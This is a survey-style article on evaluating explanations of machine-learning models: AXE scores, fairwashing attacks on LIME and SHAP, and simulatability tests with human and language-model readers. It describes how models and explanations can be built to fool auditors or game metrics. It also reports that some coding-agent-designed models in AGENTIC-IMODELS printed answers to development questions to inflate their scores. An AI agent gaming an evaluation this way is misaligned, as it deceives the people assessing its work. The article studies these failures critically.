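| COMPAS, LIME | 0.006, 0 | 0.481, 0.479 | 0.992, 0.739 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 0.006, 0.035 | 0.091, 0.077 | 0.968, 0.761 |
| Crime, LIME | 0.103, 0 | 0.479, 0.460 | 1.000, 0.765 |
| Crime, SHAP | 0.089, 0.006 | 0.446, 0.429 | 0.985, 0.765 |

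AXE passed on all ten models, PGI on seven and PGU on three. Some of PGI's passes were poor. For the COMPAS model built to fool LIME, PGI gave the protected attribute a score of 0.006 but gave features that were neither protected nor foils an average of 0.067. Rawal and colleagues argue convincingly that PGI and PGU also rely on artificial inputs, so a model designed to mislead LIME and SHAP can mislead these metrics too.

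The test was also about as easy for AXE as it could be. One feature determined the output on real records, so neighbours on that feature nearly always had the same output, while the foils predicted the output much less accurately. A company that expected an AXE audit would choose a foil that was closely correlated with the protected attribute.

### Features the model ignores

Suppose every applicant in the loan example has savings of exactly twice their income. Measuring by savings instead of income doubles every distance and leaves the neighbours unchanged, so an explanation that names savings gets a perfect AXE of 1 even though the model never uses savings.

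The correlation needn't be perfect. Say income and savings are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the model approves anyone with an above-average income. With plenty of data and a suitably large k, naming savings gets an AXE of

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 0.67 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.86 for 0.9 and 0.955 for 0.99. The lowest score for a correct explanation in the fairwashing experiment was also 0.955.

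So AXE measures how useful the named features are for predicting the output. That is enough for forecasting the model's decisions about similar people, where savings would predict nearly as well as income, but not for a refusal notice. Shanklin and colleagues cite the official interpretation of the American rules, under which the reasons must describe factors "actually considered or scored". Such notices are also meant to help people improve their applications, and an applicant who saved more because the notice named savings would be refused again.

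AXE can mislead an auditor in two ways. A harmless feature that is correlated with race can score well and hide discrimination. Race can also score well when the model never uses it, because it is correlated with a feature the model does use. A high AXE for race is therefore a good reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't prove how the model works.

This weakness comes partly from avoiding unrealistic inputs. To find out whether the model uses income or savings when the two always move together, an evaluator has to change one without the other, which produces an applicant unlike anyone in the data. A deletion test does this, so it can separate the two, but it relies on the model's behaviour in unfamiliar cases.

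An explanation can also score highly without any knowledge of the model's workings. The measure most similar to AXE is EVAL-X, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* to detect explanation methods that encode the prediction in their choice of features. EVAL-X measures how well the values of the chosen features predict the true label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film-review classifications that were built from the predicted labels, with no other access to the model. These explanations, of ten words each, reached an accuracy of 83.7% on EVAL-X.

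AXE can be gamed in a similar way. If a model predicts yes for half of the records, a vote based on an irrelevant feature will match its output about half the time by luck. With ten such features whose votes are independent, at least one will match the model's output for 99.9% of records. An explanation method that tried the features in turn and named the first one that matched would score almost perfectly at n = 1.

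An explanation can also name relevant features but leave out important information. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give the example of patients with chest pain. A heart scan is informative if a blood test suggests heart injury; otherwise, a chest X-ray may be. An explanation that names only the scan or the X-ray omits the blood test that determined which one mattered. They prove that when explanations are limited to one feature, EVAL-X can score this kind of explanation higher than one without hidden information.

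The same thing happens with AXE. Suppose a model uses three independent yes/no features, a, b and c, each equally likely to be yes or no, and copies a when c is yes and b when c is no. If each record's explanation names the feature the model copied, three-quarters of the records with the same value of that feature have the same output, so a majority vote among many of them is almost always right. Naming c for every record scores about 0.5, although c affects every decision. Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every explanation without such hidden information above every explanation with it.

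### Telling equally good models apart

Several models can predict equally well while relying on different features. Such a group is called a Rashomon set, and a developer choosing among them might want explanations to show which model uses race. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that AXE is suited to this task. They define the set by similar predictions and include both the attacked models and the openly discriminatory model those models imitate.

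Their evidence is the 2025 fairwashing experiment, with the same numbers. The models in that experiment used the same protected attribute on real records and differed only on artificial inputs, so AXE rightly favoured the same explanation for all of them. The developer needs to tell apart models that use different features on real records, and the experiment didn't include any.

AXE can't distinguish such models if their outputs on the table are identical, because it uses no other information about them. In the example with savings, one lender could approve applicants with incomes above 3 and another those with savings above 6. They would make the same decision about every applicant, so the explanation "income" would get the same AXE score for both, although only the first lender uses income. If the models disagree about a few applicants, AXE can use those disagreements, but the scores may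 differ very little.

Rawal and colleagues repeat their objection that agreement scores can stay the same when a linear model's weights change. AXE has the same limitation because it uses only the order of the features. With two features there are only two possible orders, so AXE can't give an explanation a higher score for getting the ratio of the weights right.

### Comparing scores between models

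The score of a useless explanation depends on how often the model outputs yes. If it does so for a share p of records and the named feature is irrelevant, a single neighbour gives the right answer with probability p² + (1 − p)². With three neighbours, the expected score is 0.50 for a model that approves half of all applicants and about 0.88 for one that approves 90%. A score of 0.90 for the second model is therefore worse than 0.80 for the first. The improvement over a useless explanation is roughly 0.2 of the maximum possible for the second model and 0.6 for the first.

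Rawal and colleagues say that AXE gives uninformative explanations values near 0.5, but this is true only when the outputs are balanced. In their experiment, explanations naming neither the protected attribute nor a foil averaged about 0.53 on COMPAS and 0.79 on the crime data. The difference may come partly from the balance of outputs and partly from features correlated with the protected attribute.

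They also compared seven explanation methods, including a random one, on four datasets. They report that none of the earlier metrics reliably distinguished the random explanations from the others, and that PGI and PGU ranked the random ones particularly high. But they standardised the scores to put all the metrics on a common scale, so the results show the order of the methods but not how far above random explanations AXE scored real ones.

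The highest achievable score varies too. If a model approves people who have exactly one of two equally common, independent qualifications, naming either qualification scores about 0.5 at n = 1, although the model uses both. Even when a model uses only one feature, the score depends on how smoothly the output changes with that feature. If incomes are evenly spaced and a model approves two applicants, refuses the next two, and so on, then with k = 3 each applicant away from the ends has one neighbour with the same output and two with the opposite output, so the vote is wrong for all of these applicants. Income is the complete explanation, but its AXE is close to 0. The same explanation would score close to 1 on the same applicants if the model used a single income threshold.

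Selbæk and Hammer found a related problem when they measured how much their score improved after fitting a multiplier to each curve. On the same strongly correlated data, the gain was 59% for a neural network and 3.9% for a random forest. Even with independent features, where the gain should be zero, the forest's ranged from −1.5% to −4.1%, so they recommend a separate zero point for each model class. They also ran a control without any explanation, building the curves directly from the model's outputs. It scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence curves.

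AXE needs a similar control before its scores can be compared between models. An evaluator can estimate the lowest meaningful score by naming random features for the same model and data. The highest is harder to estimate. Searching for the best features separately for each record would find some that recover the model's prediction by chance, putting the maximum near 1 for almost any model. Using one ranking for all records would ignore real differences in why the model made each prediction.

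## Testing whether a reader can work out what a model will do

AXE uses a nearest-neighbour vote to predict a model's outputs. In a simulatability test, a reader, either a person or a language model, makes the predictions using the model itself or an explanation of it. The predictions are compared with the model's actual outputs, even when those outputs are wrong. The score is the share of correct predictions or, if the model outputs numbers, the average gap between the predictions and the outputs.

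*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), following earlier work, defines two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output for an input, such as whether the lender will approve someone with an income of 4 and a debt of 2. In counterfactual simulation, the reader already knows that the lender approved this applicant and predicts the decision if the debt rose to 4.

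### Working through a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked each of 1,000 people online to run three models themselves: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three units in a hidden layer. The data were artificial, with two to five features called a, b and so on, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. All three models could classify the data perfectly.

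Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the regression and the network, they filled in a worksheet with a box for each multiplication and sum. The researchers then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for redoing them. The table shows the share of correct answers among the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried properly.

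| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing yes or no gives the right answer half the time. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, the share who did work it out is twice the accuracy minus one. That share is 54% for the tree, 27% for the regression and 20% for the network on the original input. It drops to 7% for the network on the changed input.

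This order matches the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to follow than networks. But the regression's score is low for a model that researchers routinely call transparent, even though the worksheet needed at most five multiplications, some addition and a final formula that people could paste into a search engine. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand the worksheets. They also found no good evidence that the regression was easier than the network on the original input, perhaps because the two worksheets looked similar.

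The experiment can't separate the effect of a model's class from that of its size. Slack and colleagues measured size by counting the operations a computer needs to run each model. In one of their trees, a path with five levels takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. People made more mistakes on trees as the count rose, but there was no clear trend for the regressions or the networks. Every network needed more operations than any regression, so the networks may have been harder only because they were larger. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed over 100 operations and sometimes took people more than half an hour. The study had no trees or regressions with that many operations because they might have been too big to display.

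### The same formula with and without its coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, kept the model class fixed and varied what people saw. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some had a version with two features and others a version with eight. Some saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. The two-feature version was

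price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

and both versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test.

Participants first saw the model's predictions for ten apartments, then guessed what it would predict for new ones. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. People who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest, even larger than those made by people who saw no formula. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. The comparison involving the eight-feature formula wasn't planned in advance.

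People can predict a model's output fairly well without a formula by reasoning from examples. One of the ten training apartments had one bathroom and 540 square feet, and so did one of the test apartments. Anyone who remembered the first prediction could give the second without knowing anything about coefficients. So a good score alone doesn't show that a description helped. The evaluator also needs to run a no-explanation control, in which readers take the same test without the description.

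Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price, but those who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without its coefficients. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, which the model priced at an implausible $1.5 million. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment where the researchers pointed out the odd layout, so the coefficients had probably distracted people from it.

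*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared transparent models with opaque models that came with explanations, using public policy problems. The study did not find that the transparent models were more explainable, or that there was a direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It suggests that extra information about a model may confuse people, which fits the results for the eight-feature formula.

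### Measuring what an explanation adds

If a model is too big to work through, the reader needs an explanation, and the test has to separate the explanation's effect from what the reader could have guessed without it. Hase and Bansal (2020) did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by testing the same people before and after they saw explanations. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. The study used one neural network that classified sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and another that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

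The forward test went as follows:

1. The student studies 16 examples with the network's predictions.
2. The student predicts the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student returns to the original 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The student predicts the output for the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. The new inputs must differ from the explained ones because some explanations reveal the answer. LIME's, for example, included the predicted output. Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of inputs that the network got right and wrong, so a student who ignored the network and gave the true label would score only 50%.

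The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction changes. Prototype shows a similar learned example, and the composite method combines LIME and the other three methods. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same responses grouped once by type of data and once by type of test.

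| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these effects, LIME on tables and Prototype on counterfactual tests, were statistically significant. The margins of error were mostly around nine or ten points, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits. It could also have found benefits that don't exist, because the table has 20 comparisons and about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if no method helped. Prototype is also hard to compare with the other methods because it replaces the network's last layer, so its explanations describe a slightly different model.

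One test item shows how an explanation can be correct but useless for prediction. The network classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as favourable, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that prediction. Students then had to predict the network's output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help them. The network classified the new version as unfavourable, and only 7 of the 13 responses, pooled across all the explanation methods, were correct after students had seen explanations.

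The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Students rated the composite among the best methods, although it had no clear effect on their predictions.

User studies still follow this before-and-after design. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to language models' self-explanations, with both people and language models as readers.

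### A language model as the reader

Studies with people are hard to scale, so researchers have started using language models as readers. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model is given a description of the task and examples with the explained model's predictions, then predicts that model's outputs on new examples.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, went further and scored different model classes with one set of questions. Their "agent interpretability score" is the share of questions that a language model answers correctly from a fitted model's printed text alone. The printed text might be an equation, a tree diagram or a ranking of features. There are 200 questions of six kinds:

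| Kind of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Which features matter, and in which direction | 32 |
| The output for a given input | 43 |
| How the output changes when an input changes | 32 |
| The input needed for a given output | 28 |
| The model's structure, such as its thresholds | 28 |
| Outputs for curved or otherwise complicated data | 37 |

The researchers used 43 of the questions to develop new models and held out the other 157 for testing. The reader was usually GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

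Their worked example is ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They generated data from the rule y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third feature, x₂, that has no effect. The fitted model printed

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

along with a few technical details. One question asks for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0. The reader has to calculate 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and an answer within a set tolerance passes. The language model passed three of the four sample questions. It failed the one that runs backwards and asks which input would produce an output of 8.50.

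Singh and colleagues say the text contains the information needed to answer this question but doesn't make the answer easy to find, whereas a tree shows its possible outputs at the leaves. However, their stated answer doesn't fit the equation. They give x₀ = 2.18 with the other features at 0, which produces about 6.51. An output of 8.50 needs x₀ to be about 2.85. If x₁ were 1, 2.18 would be nearly right, so they may have misdescribed the inputs. If the question contained the same mistake, a reader who solved the equation correctly would have failed.

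The table gives scores on the held-out questions for three of the 16 existing models compared and for HingeEBM, one of 467 models that coding agents designed to score well. To calculate the prediction rank, Singh and colleagues ranked all 483 models by their errors on each of 65 real datasets and averaged the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Model | Interpretability score | Prediction rank |
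|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.69 | 0.60–0.82 |
| HSTree-mini, a tree with 8 leaves | 0.66 | 0.60–0.82 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Ordinary least squares is plain linear regression, so its equation describes the model completely, yet it scored only 0.69. Errors in the reader's arithmetic probably explain part of this. On the development questions, pooled over all the models, readers named the most important feature 97% of the time but correctly predicted an output from twelve active features only 24% of the time. The marking may also lower the score, because the right answer sometimes comes from the fitted model and sometimes from the rule that generated the data. A linear model that fits a curve badly can therefore lose marks even if the reader understands it perfectly.

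The score may have some practical value. GPT-4o compared the work of four data-analysis agents with experts' analyses, and rated it 8% to 73% better on average when the agents could use ten of the new models. Recommending two existing packages of interpretable models to the agents made little difference. But many of the new models also predict well, so the gains may not come from readability alone.

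### What a nearest-neighbour model would print

None of the 16 existing models is a nearest-neighbour model. The score of such a model would depend almost entirely on what it printed. Standard software prints little more than the model's name and the value of k, so a reader could answer questions about the outputs only by luck.

The complete description of a nearest-neighbour model is its list of training records. This would work well for the lender's five past applicants, because a reader can calculate five distances and count the votes. But Singh and colleagues illustrate some of their models with 300 records of four features, and printing these with their outcomes would take 1,500 numbers. To predict one output, the reader would have to do about 3,300 subtractions, squarings and additions and then find the smallest distances, whereas a linear equation with four features takes eight operations.

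Questions about features would be harder still, because the reader would have to repeat the whole calculation for each change to a feature.

A developer could give the reader something shorter, such as a few typical records or a linear equation fitted to the model's outputs. The questions would then be easier, but the reader would be simulating an approximation of the model. The same nearest-neighbour model, making the same predictions, could therefore score close to zero or quite high depending on which explanation the reader gets.

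### How the printout and the reader change the score

HingeEBM's printed text can differ greatly from the model it describes. HingeEBM fits a piecewise-linear model and, when that leaves enough variation unexplained, adds a correction from an explainable boosting machine, which sums one learned curve per feature. The text shows only a simplified linear equation, under the heading "Ridge Regression". In one example, the rule behind the data gives x₂ a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above, but the text gives a slope of 1.54 everywhere. With x₂ at −2 and the other features at 0, a reader using the text would predict about −3.2. The rule gives −0.6, and the hidden correction moves the model's output towards that value.

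HingeEBM can still score 0.71 because the questions use artificial data, much of it simple enough for a linear equation to be nearly right. Its prediction rank comes from real datasets, where the hidden correction can change its outputs more. A high score and a good rank together therefore don't show that anyone could use HingeEBM's text to predict its outputs on the real data.

Some of the agent-designed models printed answers to the development questions, which was a more open form of cheating. Singh and colleagues noticed because these models did much worse on the held-out questions.

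The text of a transparent model can also be unreadable. A person could in principle work out an explainable boosting machine's prediction by looking up each feature's value on its curve and adding the results, but the model scored only 0.49 on the held-out questions. On the development questions, its score fell to about zero when the newer GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o as the reader. TabPFN's score also fell to about zero and a large tree ensemble's fell from 0.53 to 0.15, while small trees scored higher than before. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. So some of TabPFN's 0.17 is probably luck, and a control with the text withheld would show how much.

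The two readers' scores had a correlation of 0.83 across 41 models, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the scores themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores had a similar correlation with GPT-4o's but were mostly higher, so a score of 0.6 from one reader can't be compared with 0.6 from another.

A reader may also predict a model's output correctly without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises for language models. For example, anyone who knows English can guess that a classifier will label a glowing film review favourable. Testing readers on equal numbers of the model's right and wrong predictions, as Hase and Bansal did, removes much of this advantage.

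If the reader could run code, the test would no longer distinguish a model that a person can follow from one that only a computer can run. A language model acting as the reader could load the 300 printed records and calculate the nearest-neighbour prediction exactly, and it could do the same for a neural network if the text included all the weights. Every fully printed model would then score close to 1 on predicting outputs.

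### Rating an explanation instead of using it

Asking a judge whether an explanation is good is easier than testing what a reader can do with it. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used ratings to compare explanations of four models that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. One was SARIMAX, a classical formula that combines recent consumption, the last forecast error, consumption a year earlier and the number of public holidays. The others were XGBoost and a random forest, both tree ensembles, and a small neural network.

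Three language models wrote 660 explanations of these forecasts for non-experts. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts, and helpfulness. No people took part. Some explanations of the opaque models drew on SHAP or LIME, but those of SARIMAX never did, so the fairest comparison leaves out the explanations that used either method. This leaves 66 explanations per forecasting model. The middle column gives R², the share of the variation in consumption that the forecasts account for.

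| Model | R² | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.69 | 4.39 |
| Random forest | 0.37 | 4.17 |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 4.16 |
| SARIMAX | 0.55 | 4.10 |

SARIMAX forecast better than the random forest and the neural network, both of which the researchers had deliberately made weak, but its explanations had the lowest average rating. Lukassen and colleagues call this an interpretability paradox. They suggest that language models' training data may contain more writing about feature importance than about the coefficients of time-series models.

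The evidence for a paradox is weak. The gap between SARIMAX and the neural network is 0.06 on a five-point scale, and the 66 explanations of each model cover only three forecasts, so one awkward forecast could affect a third of the explanations. The prompts also differed. For SARIMAX, the writers received a full statistical summary with coefficients, standard errors and diagnostics, which they had to explain in at most 200 plain words. For the other models, they received only the prediction, the feature values and some measures of past accuracy.

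The writers had no information about how the random forest or the neural network had reached its forecast, yet the judges gave their explanations more than 4 out of 5. The accuracy rubric covered whether an explanation correctly reported the information in the prompt, and judges were not supposed to penalise it for leaving out anything the prompt didn't contain. The ratings therefore mostly measure plausibility and clear writing. Adding SHAP or LIME raised the average rating of explanations for the opaque models only from 4.24 to 4.28.

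Suppose a model forecasts weekly electricity use as half of last week's figure plus 90 kWh. A judge might give full marks to the explanation "You used a lot of electricity last week, so expect another high week", because it is clear and correct. But a reader who knows that last week's figure was 200 kWh can't tell from it whether the forecast is 190 or 210. The explanation "Half of last week's figure plus 90" sounds more technical and might get a lower rating, but the reader can use it to calculate that the forecast is 190 kWh.

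Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the quality of explanations, not their usefulness, and that they didn't test whether people understand SARIMAX. They could test this by giving people the explanations and asking what each model would have forecast if the previous week's consumption had been 20 kWh higher.

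## Predicting a language model's answers with and without an explanation

People in the apartment-price experiment could predict a model fairly well from its earlier outputs, without seeing its formula. Simple programs can do the same for a language model by copying its answers to similar questions or fitting a formula to them. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used four such programs as a standard for explanations to beat. It compared them with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which did the same prediction task with and without explanations.

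### The ALMANACS test

ALMANACS consists of yes/no questions on twelve topics related to AI safety, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and self-preservation. Each question comes from a template with five gaps. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single person, and the gaps hold details such as the size of the group and who the single person is. Each gap has 15 possible phrases. The test questions combine these phrases in new ways and include some that never appear in the training questions. Each topic has 15 templates, and each template produces 500 training questions and 50 test questions.

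The questions have no objectively correct answers. If they did, an explanation could help just by teaching the subject. For example, if a model usually gets calculus right, a calculus lesson would help someone predict its answers without containing any information about the model.

The task is to predict the probability y that the model answers yes. If the prediction is ỹ, one measure of error is the distance |y − ỹ|. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

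y log(y/ỹ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − ỹ))

Both measures are 0 for a perfect prediction, but the divergence penalises overconfidence more. For example, if y is 0.3, predictions of 0.5 and 0.1 are equally far from it, but their divergences are 0.08 and 0.15.

The simple predictors use the model's answers to the training questions from the same template:

- The training average predicts the mean probability of yes.
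- One nearest neighbour copies the answer to the training question with the most similar embedding.
- Three nearest neighbours averages the answers to the three most similar questions.
- Logistic regression learns to predict the probability from the embedding.

GPT-4 predicts a language model's answer to a test question from the ten most similar training questions and the model's answers to them. In the no-explanation control, it receives nothing else. In the other conditions, it also receives an explanation of each of the ten answers, but never of the answer it has to predict.

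Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl, which has 3 billion weights, and vicuna-7b-v1.3, which has 7 billion. The first kind was a counterfactual, the most similar training question for which the model's probability differed by more than 0.2. The second was the model's own written explanation. The other two listed the 25 words or word pieces that scored highest, one by attention and the other by integrated gradients. The table gives average errors, so lower is better.

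| Predictor | KL, flan-alpaca | KL, vicuna | Distance, flan-alpaca | Distance, vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
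| GPT-4, self-explanations | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4, integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

No kind of explanation reliably improved on the control. Counterfactuals had the most notable success, cutting GPT-4's divergence on flan-alpaca's sycophancy questions from 0.19 to 0.15. But logistic regression scored 0.14 on the same questions without any explanations. It also beat unaided GPT-4 on four of flan-alpaca's other eleven topics, although it learned from all 500 training questions instead of ten.

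Some differences depend on the error measure. For flan-alpaca, predicting from one nearest neighbour is worse than using the training average by KL divergence but slightly better by distance, presumably because copying a single answer sometimes produces a very confident mistake. Vicuna's self-explanations appear to make predictions worse by KL divergence, but most of the increase comes from one topic, situational awareness, where the divergence was 0.27 with the explanations and 0.12 without them. By distance, the error on that topic was the same with and without them.

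### Selected questions and a well-informed control

Mills and colleagues tested logistic regression on questions they chose because it did badly on them. GPT-4 wrote 6,812 templates. The researchers dropped those for which a model's answers hardly varied, then kept the 15 in each topic that were hardest for logistic regression. They wanted questions that drew out complicated behaviour, which is reasonable, since nobody needs an explanation to predict a model that follows a simple pattern. But logistic regression would probably do better on unselected questions, and GPT-4's small lead over it might disappear.

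They also selected the questions separately for each model, so GPT-4's lower error for vicuna doesn't show that vicuna is the more predictable model.

The control is partly a nearest-neighbour method, since it gives GPT-4 the answers to the ten most similar training questions. The experiment therefore measures what explanations add to ten well-chosen examples. Explanations might be more helpful to a reader who had seen only one of the model's answers. The counterfactuals are also training questions, so the counterfactual condition gives GPT-4 up to ten more examples, chosen because their answers were different.

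The explanations often contained little that would apply to a new question. In a published sample, the highest-scoring words included "would" and "choose", which appear in every question from that template. The self-explanations discussed the details of the original question but not how changing those details would change the answer. Ten people who took a portion of the same test also showed no clear overall benefit from explanations.

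Vicuna's self-explanations did slightly help GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker predictor than GPT-4. On three topics, they reduced the KL divergence of its predictions from 0.15 to 0.12. This was still worse than logistic regression and GPT-4 without explanations, which both scored 0.09 on those topics.

### A linear model takes the same test

To check that GPT-4 could use a good explanation, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a linear one. The linear model scores each phrase by where its embedding falls along the direction in which the 15 options for that gap differ most. It then adds the five scores, each multiplied by a random positive weight, and converts the sum into a probability of yes.

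The researchers wrote two explanations of this model. The vague one lists which gaps matter most and which phrases push the answer towards yes or no. The exact one gives the weights and the scores of the phrases used in training, so GPT-4 only has to estimate the scores of new phrases.

| Predictor | KL divergence for the linear model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no explanation | 0.54 |
| Training average | 0.41 |
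| Logistic regression | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, vague explanation | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, exact explanation | 0.16 |

Both explanations helped a great deal, so the test can detect a useful explanation. A general inability to use explanations therefore can't be why GPT-4 failed to benefit from explanations of the language models.

Without an explanation, GPT-4 predicted the linear model's answers much less accurately than either language model's, and less accurately than guessing the training average each time. This is probably because GPT-4's own answer to a moral dilemma is a decent guide to another language model's answer but no guide to the output of a formula with random weights, which might score treating a patient with pneumonia above treating one with a head injury for no medical reason.

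Predictions still had some error even with the exact explanation, partly because of arithmetic mistakes. In one published sample, GPT-4 set up the sum correctly but got −1.24 instead of −1.14. It then dropped the minus sign and predicted a 77.5% chance of yes, when the correct total implied about 24%.

The experiment used the same test for the linear model and the language models, but their explanations were not comparable. The researchers knew the linear model's formula and described the whole model, whereas the language models' explanations came from automatic methods and covered one answer at a time. Nobody could have written out vicuna's weights in a form that GPT-4 could use. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that linear models are easier to explain than language models.

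### Measuring the gain against the room for improvement

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave their predictors much less to start with: one of the model's answers instead of ten. They tested the self-explanations of 18 language models from 2025, using seven datasets. Six are standard tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing. The other contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The test has four steps:

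1. The model reads a record written out as a short description, such as a patient's age and test results. It answers a yes/no question, such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A predictor sees the record, the answer and a new record, and predicts the model's answer for the new one.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer the model actually gives.

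In the six tables, the researchers grouped numbers such as age into bands, and the new record is a real one that then differs from the original in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, which an earlier method produced by changing one feature at a time. Each dataset has 1,000 pairs of records, 7,000 in all, and five language models make the predictions.

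Let A₀ be the predictors' average accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. The simplest measure of the explanation's value is A₁ − A₀, but this penalises models that are easy to predict anyway. If A₀ is 90%, the rise can't exceed 10 points. The largest possible rise is 1 − A₀, so Mayne and colleagues divide by that:

normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes. If E₀ = 1 − A₀ and E₁ = 1 − A₁ are the two error rates, the formula becomes (E₀ − E₁)/E₀. A gain of 1 means that no errors remain, 0 means that the explanation made no difference, and a negative gain means that it added errors.

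All 18 models had positive gains, from 0.11 to 0.37. Here are seven of them:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 |
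| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 |

The gain rose steadily with size across the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest score. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason for longer made little or no difference. Olmo 3's developers published versions from each stage of training, and the gain rose during the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

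A higher gain doesn't mean that a model's answers are easier to predict. With explanations, the predictors were more accurate for Gemini 3 Flash than for Gemma 3 4B, but Gemma has the higher gain because its answers were harder to predict without them. The accuracy with explanations is more useful for choosing a model whose decisions people can anticipate, and the gain is more useful for studying how informative the explanations are.

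The gain also varied widely between datasets. Across all the models, it was 0.43 for diabetes but 0.06 for the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's overall gain was 0.34, but its gain on the dilemmas was −0.30, which means its explanations made the predictors considerably worse on that dataset.

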